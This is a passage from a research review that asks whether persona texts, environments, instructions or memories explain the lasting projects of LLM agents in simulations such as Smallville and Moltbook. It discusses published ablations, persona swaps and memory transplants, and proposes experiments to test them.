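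The setting can have a similar effect. If a town offers only a garden and a café, many agents will garden, whatever their personas. Li and Tao argue that the environment is often the dominant cause of what happens in a society and that simulations tend to treat it as a passive stage. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) adds that closed worlds with predefined tasks leave little room for new behavior. To test for this, a researcher could keep the personas and add a workshop, a library and a music room. If the agents then stop gardening, the lack of alternatives was part of the cause.

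Instructions outside the persona text are the third place to look. Many simulations tell the model to stay in character. Swapping the persona may then have a large effect, which the persona did cause, but partly because the model was instructed to use it. Running the swap with and without that instruction would show how much of the effect depends on the instruction.

Such steering is common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose September 2026 version covers 576 studies, found that 50.6 percent of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. Among open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville, only 37.5 percent of the studies with enough information to judge avoided this. When the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter rules, the reported group behavior often disappeared or reversed. They don't object to personas in general. Making most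 agents selfish would spoil a general study of sharing but would be fine in a study of how selfish people share. By the same logic, the seed text "is planning a garden" is acceptable in a study of how agents carry out stated aims but would ruin a study of whether they come up with the idea of a garden themselves.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes the experiment. In the same audit, six recent models correctly identified a study's aim from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore recommends keeping agents unaware of the design, but *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* found that telling the model about the random assignment made its simulated people more accurate. Both recommendations are mainly about imitating humans. To find out where a project in an existing simulation came from, it makes more sense to keep that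 simulation's wording in every condition.

Ye and colleagues ask for more evidence for an explanation of why something happened than for a report of an interesting pattern. One log is enough to show that an agent took up gardening, but the claim that its persona led it to garden is an explanation and needs more. In their terms, the finding would be implementation-sensitive if the gap between personas A and B disappeared when the same texts were reformatted as bulleted lists. If the gap held only in towns with a public garden, the finding would be scope-limited, and the claim should include that condition.

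## Which Smallville projects were already in the agents' descriptions?

Most of the lasting activities in Smallville match the occupations that the designers gave the agents, and none is clearly unrelated to them. It is harder to tell whether the designers also wrote the activities into the seed texts, because Park and colleagues print only John Lin's paragraph in full. For the other agents, their paper mostly contains prompts, plans, conversations and interview answers from after a simulation had begun.

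Some of the missing text is easy to infer. Each agent's paragraph gave an occupation, so Klaus Mueller's almost certainly mentioned that he studies sociology. John's paragraph also mentioned what his wife and son do. The table compares these details with each activity.

| Activity | Known or inferred content of the seed texts | Type of aim |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy Lin's composition | He studies music theory | Stated or implied, probably stated |
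| Klaus Mueller's paper on gentrification | He studies sociology | Stated or implied, probably stated |
| Mei Lin's research paper | She is a college professor | Stated or implied |
| Latoya Williams's photography project | Nothing about her work | Impossible to determine |
| John Lin's pharmacy work | He runs the pharmacy and wants medication to be easier to get | Stated |
| John's run for mayor | He likes to discuss local politics | Not stated, possibly implied |
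| Isabella Rodriguez's party | She intends to hold it | Stated |
| Sam Moore's candidacy | He is running for mayor | Stated |

"Stated or implied" means that the aim suits the agent's occupation, and so is at least implied, but the paper doesn't show whether the designers also wrote it into the agent's description. Nobody has asked readers to predict aims from these descriptions, so "implied" is a judgment.

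Isabella's party and Sam's candidacy are the simplest cases, because the designers entered both at the start. Isabella began the simulation intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café from five to seven on February 14, and Sam began with a memory of his candidacy. The designers then measured how far the news spread.

### Eddy's composition

The description at the top of Eddy's planning prompt probably preserves part of his seed text almost word for word. He studies music theory and composition, loves to explore musical styles and is always looking for ways to expand his knowledge. John's paragraph likewise gives an occupation, something he loves to do and something he is always looking for ways to do. Eddy's composition project appears in a later sentence of his description, which has no counterpart in John's paragraph.

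The program also retrieved the composition as a memory about Eddy's core characteristics, next to the fact that he is a student. This doesn't establish that the composition was part of his original description, because a sentence that reads like a settled fact about a character may be only hours old. For example, when John sees Eddy in the garden, John's prompt includes the facts that Eddy has been working on a composition and that he likes to walk around the garden when he thinks about music. Neither is in John's original paragraph. John could have learned about the composition when he talked with Eddy before classes, and the remark about walking could come from something John saw or from the model's own summary.

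Isabella decorated the café on February 13 and held the party on the 14th, so the two-day simulation probably covered those dates. Eddy's printed plan is for the 13th. If it belongs to that simulation, the composition was in his description on the first morning, before he could have picked it up from a conversation. The designers must then have written it, unless the model added it while condensing their text.

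However, the same prompt contains an outline of what Eddy did on the 12th, and one of Klaus's printed plans is also for the 12th, so these examples may come from a different or longer simulation, or the designers may have supplied a previous day. "Probably stated" still seems the best reading for Eddy. Even if his seed text never mentioned a composition, a student of music theory and composition is far more likely than a pharmacist to have one due for class.

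### Klaus's paper on gentrification

Klaus's project, a research paper on the effect of gentrification on low-income communities, is the best documented. Park and colleagues print his answers to 25 interview questions, and seven mention his paper, including those about his occupation, his interests and what he will be doing at 6 and 10 p.m.

Klaus's introduction of himself suggests where his gentrification paper came from. He gives his name, age and studies, then his passion for social justice and for exploring different perspectives, and finally what he is "currently" researching. The persona fields that Hu and colleagues print for Isabella in their tutorial come in the same order, with her name and age first, then her occupation and what she loves to do, then her current activity. If Klaus's answer followed his own fields, the paper was in the current activity field. It would still be unclear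 whether the designers wrote that entry or the program updated it during the run.

Klaus also seems to be writing about gentrification in a separate simulation, so the topic is unlikely to have come from a chance conversation in the original one. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which presents a cheaper way of running such agents, includes interview answers that appear to be Klaus's. The agent attends Oak Hill College, eats at Hobbs Cafe, spends his evenings in the library and expects to be finishing his sociology paper on gentrification at ten at night.

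Despite the repetition, the language model could still be the source. Gentrification is an ordinary topic for a sociology student who cares about social justice, and a model that received only that description might choose it often. An easy test would be to give the model the description without any project and ask a hundred times what the student is writing about. If gentrification came up only three times, its appearance in both simulations would be strong evidence that it came from the seed text, but if it came up sixty times, the model could have supplied it twice on its own.

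Klaus's memory stream also contains a general conclusion that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program produces such conclusions, called reflections, by asking the model what it can infer from a numbered list of recent memories, and stores each one with the numbers of the memories that support it. The first memory on Klaus's list is that he is writing a research paper, so the project came before the reflection. The reflection is therefore not evidence that he developed the commitment through experience, though it may have helped to keep him working on the project.

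Klaus did gain interests through experience. When the researchers asked what inspired him most, he mentioned local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, along with his research. He had probably picked up some of this in conversation, since people in town were discussing politics and medication is John's business. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Klaus's own interest seems to have spread to his fellow student Wolfgang Schulz, who is interested in the impact of gentrification on poetry. In both simulations, though, Klaus's paper was still about gentrification.

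### Mei, Latoya and the other artists and scholars

The evidence for Mei's project is one clause in the account of John's morning. After breakfast, she leaves to teach and work on her research paper. A college professor would predictably be writing a research paper, but Park and colleagues don't report what Mei's is about or whether she worked on it again the next day. Her paper may not meet the definition of a project.

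Latoya's case is even weaker. She meets Sam in Johnson Park and tells him she is there to take photos for a project. When they meet again, he asks how the project is going, and she says it is going well. Park and colleagues use the exchange to show that Sam remembers her, and it does show that, but not that she took any photographs. The model had to give Latoya something to say to a stranger in a park, and "a project" would explain her presence whether or not her seed text mentioned one. After that, both agents had a memory of the project, which was enough to produce the second conversation.

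The published account of Latoya doesn't give her occupation, so it's unclear whether her description implied her project. It would have at least implied the project if the designers had made her a photographer. If she were a nurse instead, hers would be the most interesting case in Smallville, because her occupation wouldn't explain the project.

Some other agents also seem to have long-running projects. Rajiv Patel, a painter, is preparing for a show and gives that as his reason for missing Isabella's party. Ayesha Khan is writing a thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays. A reader would expect such projects from a painter and a student, but their seed texts are unpublished too. Park and colleagues report no surprising projects, but this is weak evidence that none arose, because they chose their examples to show memory, planning and social behavior and did not list every agent's long-term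 aims.

### John's pharmacy and his run for mayor

John's work at the pharmacy is the only activity in the group that can be checked against a complete seed text, because only his was published in full. It mentions both his job and his wish to make medication easier to get. The job is a routine rather than a project, and the paper reports nothing he did about the wish.

John's run for mayor came from a user's instruction rather than his description. The user typed one sentence as John's "inner voice", and John decided to run against Sam. Without that instruction, he seems to have supported Sam. When a user posing as a reporter asked who was running, John answered that he, his neighbor Yuriko Yamamoto and his colleague Tom Moreno had all agreed to vote for Sam because they liked his platform.

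The two exchanges may come from different simulations, so this isn't a controlled comparison. John's report of the agreement is also doubtful, because Tom tells Isabella in another conversation that he doesn't like Sam. But the user clearly supplied the candidacy, much as the designers supplied Isabella's party, only later. The account ends with John telling his wife and son, so it is unknown whether the candidacy became a project.

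### What "emergent" means in the Smallville paper

Park and colleagues call the social behavior in Smallville emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it directly. No rule in the software tells agents to pass on news or help with decorations. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents came up with their own aims. The researchers measured three emergent outcomes, and none of them was an agent choosing its own aim.

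News spread among the agents. At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy and only Isabella knew about her party. After two days, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The agents also formed ties. The share of possible pairs in which both agents knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 of 300 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222 pairs).

The last was coordination, which the researchers measured by attendance at the party. Of the twelve agents who had heard about it from others, five came. Three of the other seven cited conflicting commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

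The designers gave Isabella the intention to hold the Valentine's Day party and gave Maria Lopez, a student, a crush on Klaus. The model and the surrounding program then produced the invitations, the decorating and Maria's decision to ask Klaus to come with her. The party was a stated aim that organized many smaller actions. Asking Klaus was an implied aim, because the crush made it much easier to predict, although it was a single task and not a project. Without a run in which Isabella lacked the intention to hold a party, one can't be sure how much depended on it, since a hospitable café owner might have planned something for the day anyway.

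When an agent claimed to know about the party or the candidacy, Park and colleagues searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news. They found one every time, so no agent had invented its knowledge. The paper doesn't report a similar search for projects, but the same method would work. For example, a search of Eddy's memory stream could find the first entry that mentions his composition and show whether it was there when the simulation started.

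### What the 100 participants ranked

The paper's controlled experiment measured believability. Park and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each watched a replay of one agent's life in Smallville and could read its entire memory stream. The participants then saw five interview questions, one each about the agent's self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. For each question, they ranked five sources' answers from most to least believable.

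The answers came from five sources: the full system, three ablations (one without reflections, one without reflections and plans, and one without any memories), and people. For each of the 25 agents, a different paid worker watched the replay, looked through the memory stream and answered in the agent's voice. Park and colleagues used the workers' answers as a check on basic competence and did not regard them as the best that people could do.

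The human-written answers were rated 22.95, below every version with some memory. They scored slightly above the version with no memory, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The ratings are good evidence that access to memories makes an agent's answers more convincing. They can't show where the agent's aims came from, because all five sets of answers were about the same two days. Klaus had been working on his paper by the time of the interviews, and the worker who wrote his answers had watched him do it and would naturally have mentioned it too.

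Park and colleagues sensibly used a single simulation, because rerunning the town with each version would have exposed the agents to different events and made their answers hard to compare. They add that the true differences between versions were probably larger than the ones they measured, since agents running on the weaker versions would not have lived the same two days. To find out where projects come from, however, one would want to see those different events. A rerun without reflections could show whether Klaus would still be writing about gentrification on the second evening.

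The experiment also never varied the seed texts, and it is unclear whether the version without memory still had them. According to van Duijn and colleagues, every prompt includes the agent's persona description. If that was true in the interviews, all the versions had the same description, so comparing them can't show its effect. But in the paper's design, the pieces of the seed paragraph are themselves entries in the memory stream. Cutting off the whole stream would then have removed most of the seed text along with the agent's experiences, and some of the drop in believability could be due to the missing seed text. In either case, the experiment doesn't compare the influence of the seed text with that of the agent's experiences.

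Wilson and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as having made that comparison. They say Park and colleagues found that the spread of rumors and the formation of relationships came "primarily from memory and reflection mechanisms" and not from the initial prompts. They present this as a challenge to the idea that personality specifications are the main influence on behavior. The citation is wrong, because Park and colleagues removed memories only in the interviews, which tested believability, and measured rumors and relationships only in the full system. Neither part of the study varied the initial descriptions.

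The mistake doesn't undermine Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, which did vary the persona text. But it reverses what is known about the two rumors in Smallville. Both began as sentences that the designers had put into an agent's memory, so their spread depended on those sentences as well as on the agents' memory. To find out which matters more for a project, someone would have to change the seed text and the memory separately.

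## What changes when the persona is swapped, randomized or shortened?

Changing an agent's persona text can greatly alter how it writes and how it answers personality questions. It is less certain how the change affects what the agent keeps doing for hours or days, because few experiments have measured lasting behavior and none has counted projects. The closest measures available are which communities agents take part in, which partners they stay in touch with and which actions they choose in an emergency.

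### Five soul files on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One was a control agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default soul file. The others had the same setup, except that four had a different soul file, four had a different language model, and four had different operating rules, which also determined whether they kept a memory between sessions.

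The soul file had a large effect on length and also changed tone. Oracle averaged 9 words per post or comment, Explainer 261 and the control agent 92. Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, three times the control's rate, although the count includes common words such as "but" and "however". Oracle asked no questions, as its file requires.

These differences mostly show that the agents followed instructions about style. Oracle's file also includes a preference for one precise sentence over a paragraph, while Explainer's requires headers or numbered steps in long answers. None of the five soul files states a project, but one that did might have just as direct an effect.

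The number of communities an agent took part in is somewhat more relevant to projects, because it partly reflects the agent's interests. Mirror took part in 4 communities, Oracle in 5, Contrarian in 7, the control in 8 and Explainer in 9. Contrarian favored communities suited to debate, such as those about philosophy and AI. It may have had a project if it kept returning to one question there, but Wilson and colleagues counted contributions per community and did not check whether they built on one another. Because of the shared checklist, the communities an agent reached also depended partly on what other members had just written.

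Each soul file had only one agent. The agent's 400 or so sessions give a good estimate of its average, but they share one history, so they are not 400 separate tests of the file. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 and 261 words, especially as the files ask for short and long answers respectively, but it could easily explain the gap between four and nine communities. A second agent with Mirror's file would have given some idea of how much agents with the same file differ.

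In every session, the message that woke the persona agents included the instruction to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the soul file and about 400 reminders to use it. Without the reminders, an agent might have drifted further from its file as its history grew.

The control agent received the same reminder, and its default soul file encourages it to have opinions and be helpful. It therefore shows what one general-purpose persona does on Moltbook, but not what the model would do without a persona.

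### Changing the model or the rules instead

The other eight agents make it possible to compare the soul file with other influences. All eight had the default soul file.

| What differed from the control | Words per contribution | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file (4 agents) | 9–261 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96–216 | 14–20 | 1–6 |
| Rules and memory (4 agents) | 66–93 | 5–7 | 4–11 |
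| Control | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The soul file produced by far the widest range in length and disagreement. An agent's choice of communities, which matters more for projects, varied about as much with the model or the rules as with the soul file.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model had surprisingly little effect on where agents took part. They attribute the control agent's eight communities to the design of its prompts, not to its model. Their figures don't support this. The agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 wrote only in the General community, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached five communities and Qwen 3.6 Plus six. All four had the same soul file, rules and checklist as the control, so those files can't explain the differences. The control differed from the other agents in its model and its wake-up message, which for the others simply said to engage with the platform.

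Ghost had rules to be cautious about joining communities and to stay out when in doubt, yet it took part in eleven, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost formed no habitual attachments because it had no memory. Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules but kept its memory, took part in only four. But among the agents with permissive rules, the one with memory took part in more communities (eight) than the one without (five). Memory may have different effects under different rules, or even two agents with identical files may differ this much.

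One printed exchange shows how a default text could shape an agent's interests without an observer noticing. The Sonnet and GPT agents discuss what persists if using a memory always changes it. The default soul file describes them as waking up fresh each session and persisting through their files, so someone who had read it would be more likely to predict the topic than someone who had read Oracle's, which contains nothing similar. An observer who had read neither might think the interest in memory was spontaneous. If the interest had lasted all week, it might have been an implied aim. The exchange is only an illustration, since the agents may have picked up the topic from the thread they were answering.

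### Fifty agents from four persona banks

Alisch and colleagues avoided relying on single agents by repeating the simulation of their whole society of fifty agents, which had no tasks. In the main experiment, every agent used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and a Nemotron persona. An agent woke when it received a notification or after thirty minutes without activity. At set times over 65 hours, the researchers copied every agent and gave the copies personality tests outside the running world, so the questions could not influence it.

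All the agents started with an empty memory and the same platforms, so their surroundings did not differ by persona as they do in Smallville.

In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. Alisch and colleagues call a pair sustained if the two were in contact during at least seven hours in a row. Reading someone's public post counts as contact, so a sustained partner may be a close correspondent or just someone whose posts the agent often reads.

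They then replaced the persona bank or the model. Besides the survey-based Twin-2K-500, they used PersonaHub, which has short persona descriptions, and Anthology, which has longer life stories.

| Persona bank | Model | Worlds | Sustained partners per agent | Share of sustained contact with the main partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Qwen3.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| PersonaHub | Qwen3.5 | 5 | about 5 | 47% |
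| Anthology | Qwen3.5 | 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| Twin-2K-500 | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| Nemotron | Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Nemotron | GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Nemotron | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% |

Agents with Twin-2K-500 personas kept four times as many partners as agents with Nemotron personas. This result comes from repeated worlds, so it is much firmer evidence that persona texts can affect lasting behavior than the Moltbook community counts are. But replacing Qwen with Gemini increased the number of partners even more, from about 3 to 39 for agents with the same Nemotron personas, though in a single world.

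The bank comparison replaces all fifty texts at once, and the banks differ in length, format and source as well as in the people they describe. Twin-2K-500 agents might keep more partners because their personas are more sociable or because the model reacts differently to a page of survey results. Format could plausibly matter, since bullet points alone changed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Ye and colleagues. The comparison also measures only averages, so it can't show whether a particular persona leads to a particular activity. Two banks could produce the same number of partners while one population spent its days planning a festival and the other discussing medicine.

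### Persona similarity and lasting pairs

Agents with similar persona texts were barely more likely than others to form sustained pairs, which suggests that the texts may not determine whom agents stay in touch with. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and about 81 became sustained in an average world. The similarity of two agents' texts had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with how often they formed a sustained pair, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences between their answers to the main personality questionnaires had no detectable effect.

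Alisch and colleagues also tested how well such information predicts which pairs last in a world the prediction model hasn't seen. Given one pair that lasted and one that didn't, the similarity of the persona texts identified the lasting pair 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The emotions and traits the two agents expressed when they first met identified it 65 percent of the time. The best predictor was how much they communicated at that first meeting, which reached 75 percent when combined with their earlier activity.

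The persona texts appear to have influenced which agents formed pairs. In the main experiment, 23 pairs became sustained in at least four of the ten worlds. Only about 12 would have recurred that often if each agent had kept its usual number of partners but the partners had been drawn at random. The worlds shared only their starting conditions, and agents initially differed mainly in their persona texts. Some agents probably had texts that suited them to each other without being similar. For instance, a retired nurse and a young software developer might keep talking because one has a problem that the other can solve.

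A persona might likewise make a project more likely even if the two have no obvious resemblance. Measuring their similarity would miss this connection, but comparing how often the project appears under different personas would reveal it.

This recurrence also depended on the model. In ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout and the same Nemotron personas, no pair recurred in four or more worlds, although random partners would have produced about two such pairs. The persona texts alone therefore can't explain why certain Qwen agents repeatedly came together.

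### The authoritarian agent

In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Its answers to the personality tests were about 14 standard deviations outside the range of the other agents.

The agent stopped communicating before the end of the run. When the researchers continued the simulation for another 24 hours without changing anything, the agent woke 92 times but did nothing on any platform, not even read a message.

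The agent with the most extreme persona in the study gave the most extreme test answers but, at least on the final day, did nothing. A reader of its persona might have expected it to recruit followers or try to take over a group. This is one agent in one world, and the account doesn't explain why it was inactive, but the case is a good reason not to treat questionnaire results as evidence about projects. Alisch and colleagues also swapped personas and memories between this agent and others, which is relevant to how much experience and persona each influence an agent's behavior.

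### Cutting a persona down in stages

Removing part of a persona text can show which information an agent uses. Alisch and colleagues tried this with the Twin-2K-500 personas, which contain demographic details, passages survey participants wrote about themselves, and scores from psychological tests. They ran one version without the scores, one with only the participants' writing, and one with only the demographics.

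With the complete text, Twin-2K-500 agents gave test answers much further from those of the Nemotron agents than PersonaHub or Anthology agents did. Removing sections reduced this distance. Test scores in the prompt therefore seem to help make an agent's personality distinctive, but that distinctiveness was itself measured with personality tests. An agent whose prompt includes a high anxiety score can repeat that information when it answers questions about worry. The tests don't measure whether it would also spend the week differently. Each shortened version ran in only one world, so small differences between the versions mean little.

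*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), a University of Amsterdam study, looked at the behavior of 500 agents in a simulated social network similar to Twitter. The personas came from a survey of American voters. The example printed in the paper is a 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat, loves scientists and journalists, hates Donald Trump and likes wine tasting, art galleries and podcasts.

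In each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After reposting, it looked at the author's biography and decided whether to follow them. The researchers removed political statements cumulatively, starting with the lists of people and groups that an agent loved or hated, then its party and finally its vote. They ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps.

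They measured political separation with the E-I index:

EI = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

EL is the number of links between Democrats and Republicans, and IL is the number within the same party. If 10 of 100 links cross party lines, the index is (10 − 90) / 100 = −0.8. If 50 do, the index is 0.

With the complete personas, almost no links crossed party lines, compared with 20 to 33 percent on the real Twitter, according to earlier research that Michailidis and Santos cite. Removing the loves, hates and party from the agents' internal personas significantly increased cross-party links, and removing the vote increased them further. Agents also rewarded partisan authors less with reposts. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies made no significant difference. The persona text therefore seems to have worked mainly through the choosing agent's own prompt, and much less through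 what other agents could read about it.

The shortened personas still included the agent's political leaning, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it cared about. A few explicit statements of loyalty and dislike had a strong effect beyond that leaning. But the researchers removed these statements in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show how much the party or the vote alone would have mattered.

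This is good evidence that small parts of a persona can change repeated choices. It doesn't show that they change long-running projects, because the agents could only repost, share, follow or do nothing. If each step was one agent's turn, agents also had just ten turns on average. Every version kept the occupation and the hobbies, the parts most likely to lead to a project. Removing the data analyst's job or her love of art galleries would have been a more useful test, if the simulation had also let her take on a project such as organizing an exhibition.

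### Concrete facts and personality traits

Concrete facts about a character's situation may be the information that matters most. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who ask an AI assistant for help with a task. Each simulated user had a prompt modeled on OpenClaw's soul file, with an identity, personality traits, human flaws and rules for communication. Each user also had "connected memory", a set of background facts relevant to the task that the user can reveal bit by bit.

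The researchers tested 40 such users under six conditions each, for a total of 240 conversations, and kept each user's task the same across conditions. They compared six features of the users' messages, including length, vocabulary and how often the users changed the subject.

| Removed from the prompt | Features that changed significantly, of six |
|---|---|
| Personality traits | 1 |
| Human flaws | 1 |
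| Communication settings | 0 |
| All of the above | 5 |
| Connected memory | 4 |

One significant result among six features is weak evidence. Even if a component did nothing and the features were independent, at least one would appear to change about a quarter of the time. Removing the connected memory clearly had an effect. With the full prompt, a user's later messages averaged 80 percent of the length of the first, so users kept adding substantial information. Without the memory, the figure fell to 58 percent because users put nearly everything into their opening request.

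Traits, flaws and communication settings seem to overlap, so each can make up for the loss of another. This makes it harder to trace a project to a single phrase. If a persona describes a botanist who loves plants and volunteers in a park, deleting any one of these details might leave a garden project in place, while deleting all three could remove it.

The result also concerns how users pursue an assigned task within one conversation, and the study didn't test whether they would return to it the next day. Still, a persona that includes unfinished tasks gives an agent something to act on, whereas adjectives mainly affect how it acts. That fits Smallville, where Eddy Lin and Isabella Rodriguez had identical traits but quite different projects.

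*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) lengthens the persona instead, expanding a short persona card into an invented life history with summaries of whole periods, recurring activities and detailed scenes. The agent retrieves whatever is relevant to its situation. Tang and Guo tested the effect of removing parts of this history, using 50 personas and 2,500 questions, with language models grading the answers. Removing the detailed scenes most reduced agents' ability to choose actions that suited their character, while removing the summaries of life periods most reduced consistency. Removing the milestones or the historical background also lowered most scores.

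Specific past events seem useful for deciding what a character would do, but extra length alone doesn't help. In the full test of 200 personas with GPT-5.4-Mini, the short card scored 4.14 out of 5, a method that adds hundreds of attributes scored 3.98, a freely written backstory scored 4.35, and Tang and Guo's life history scored 4.61.

In another test, simulated users had to reproduce the writing and interaction styles in their descriptions. The short card did better than all four rival expansions on both styles, and only the life history did better than the card. With GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, users given the short card showed 88 percent of the specified writing features, compared with 72 to 78 percent for those given the rival expansions. Tang and Guo suggest that the material added in the rival expansions was redundant or conflicted with the original card.

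Expanding a short persona can also introduce aims that its writer never considered. The generator infers a person's educational and occupational targets and gives each period of life its own pressures and developmental tasks. A card that says only "a 35-year-old scientist in New York" might become a history in which she has wanted to found a laboratory since graduate school. If the agent then spends a week working on the laboratory, it is following an aim from the text it was given. Anyone comparing short and long personas would need to check what the expansion added before crediting the agent with a new aim.

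### Texts that state a goal

None of these experiments directly compares a persona that states a goal with one that gives only traits or demographics. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' simulation of a school shooting, where the agents' profiles contain both traits and motivations. They had a language model rewrite parts of the profiles, such as personality, motivations and backstory, while keeping name, age, gender and occupation the same. They wanted the behavior of the 80 civilians to match the proportions experts expect in a real attack, such as 12 percent freezing and 10 percent fighting.

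After each simulation, GPT-4.1 sorted every agent's actions into one of six categories, such as hiding in place or following a crowd. Its labels matched the consensus of human readers 89 percent of the time. The program then chose agents whose behavior was too common and rewrote their profiles to encourage behavior that was too rare.

Before any rewriting, the profiles made little difference to how the agents behaved. The agents had a wide range of occupations, traits and goals, but almost always hid if a hiding place was nearby or ran if they could reach an exit. Depending on the model, 46 to 49 percent of them would have had to behave differently to match the experts' proportions.

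Wang and colleagues compared two remedies: rewriting the profiles and giving agents a direct instruction, such as always to hide when in danger. The table shows the percentage of agents who would still have had to behave differently.

| Model | Original profiles | Direct instructions | Rewritten profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 38% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 8% | 10% |
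| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 21% | 10% |

Rewritten profiles improved the match in every model, so persona text can change what agents do as well as how they talk. Whether the profiles worked better than instructions depended on the model. Agents sometimes ignored an instruction that made little sense where they were, such as an order to hide when a safe exit was in sight. They might also ignore a project stated in their seed text if the simulated town offered no sensible way to pursue it.

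The effect also carried over to a different building, a simulated office. There, 49 percent of agents with the original profiles would have had to behave differently, compared with 25 percent of agents with profiles rewritten for the school and 17 percent of those with profiles rewritten for the office itself.

The changes to Robert Chen, the mathematics teacher, suggest how goals and traits might affect behavior differently. The program's first revisions were meant to make him freeze. They described him as cautious, then as anxious and easily overwhelmed, and finally gave him the goal of immediate personal safety and a tendency to withdraw into inaction. He kept hiding or running to hide, which Wang and colleagues attribute to his starting in a classroom with many hiding places. But hiding also serves the goal of personal safety better than freezing does. His behavior fitted that goal, and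 the conflicting trait had no visible effect.

The program later edited his profile to try to make him fight. He ran when the profile described him as resilient and determined, and ran again when it described him as commanding. He fought after an edit added that he valued heroism and was reluctant to flee while others were in danger. His stated values may have mattered more than the adjectives, but this case can't establish that, because the edits accumulated from one round to the next, other agents' behavior also changed, and the last edit was close to an instruction.

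This experiment changes personas and codes what agents do, but it is not a randomized test, because the program chose which agents' personas to rewrite based on their behavior and kept revising them until the result was right. Its emergency is also far too short for a long-running project.

At the other extreme, some persona descriptions contain only a personality type. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, assigned each agent in a pair one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types and had the two talk about a team meeting, disaster relief or a dispute over face masks. Each model produced 225 dialogues. Three language models then tried to identify the types from the dialogues, but they agreed little with one another. Either the types had only a slight effect on the dialogues or the judges were poor at detecting it. Either way, it would be hard to trace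 a later project to such a description with confidence, because a type such as "introverted and thinking" fits a vast number of projects.

A planning instruction can also strengthen the effect of a stated goal. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), for example, describes a system that invents several days of computer use for fictional people. One model writes a detailed description of a person, called a persona bible, and a second model compares it with existing ones for overlap in occupation, computer habits or story. The instructions for planning each new day then require the plan to continue "the persona's arcs and goals".

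Swapping the personas in this system would almost certainly change the projects, partly because the planner is instructed to continue whatever the persona text began. A persona that listed only age, region and temperament would give the planner little to continue, so the model would have to supply the aims itself.

### The missing experiment

A search of preprints published since June 2025 found no study that assigns personas at random and then codes the resulting plans or projects, though an older study or one published elsewhere may exist. Each of the experiments above lacks part of what such a study would need. Wilson and colleagues varied the persona over a week but did not repeat any condition or track the agents' aims. Alisch and colleagues repeated their worlds but tracked contacts rather than projects. Michailidis and Santos repeated their simulation, but it allowed too few actions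 for a project to develop.

*ProPerSim* (2025) produced daily schedules that could help show how an agent's plans change with its persona. It created 32 personas from different combinations of traits and had each one plan its days with an extended version of the Smallville design. Every morning, the agent chose when to get up and planned its activities by the hour, and it could change the plan as the day went on. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to make well-timed suggestions, so they evaluated the suggestions and used the schedules as background instead of comparing them across personas.

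Readers who didn't know the personas could mark which activities in the agents' schedules return over several days and build toward something. To explain what the agents choose to work on, researchers would also have to vary the personas' occupations and stated goals, and run each combination several times.

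## Can experience replace or rewrite the aims a persona sets?

Experience can change what an agent does while its persona text stays the same, and some agents can also rewrite that text. Published experiments show both effects, but none tracked whether an agent's project continued. The closest evidence comes from agents that received another agent's memories, because those memories conflict with their personas.

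### Memory transplants and persona swaps

Alisch and colleagues made copies of their agents for testing. Each copy included the agent's persona text, memories and conversation history, so the researchers could replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. They took the replacement parts from the authoritarian agent, whose test answers were extreme. In a memory transplant, an ordinary agent kept its persona text but received the authoritarian agent's memories. In a persona swap, the copy had an ordinary agent's memories and the authoritarian persona text.

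The researchers did both with twenty ordinary agents, at ten points in each agent's run. Each copy completed 40 test tasks, which gave 105 scores. They used these scores to calculate how far the copy was from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's greatest distance from that average.

| Persona text | Memories | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
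| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.898 |

The first row is above zero because individual agents differ from their average. To express how far a change moved an agent toward its donor, Alisch and colleagues use a donor-likeness index:

index = (altered agent − unaltered recipient) / (unaltered donor − unaltered recipient)

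The index is 0 if the agent stays as it was and 1 if it matches the donor. A negative value means that it moved away from the donor. For the memory transplant, the averages in the table give:

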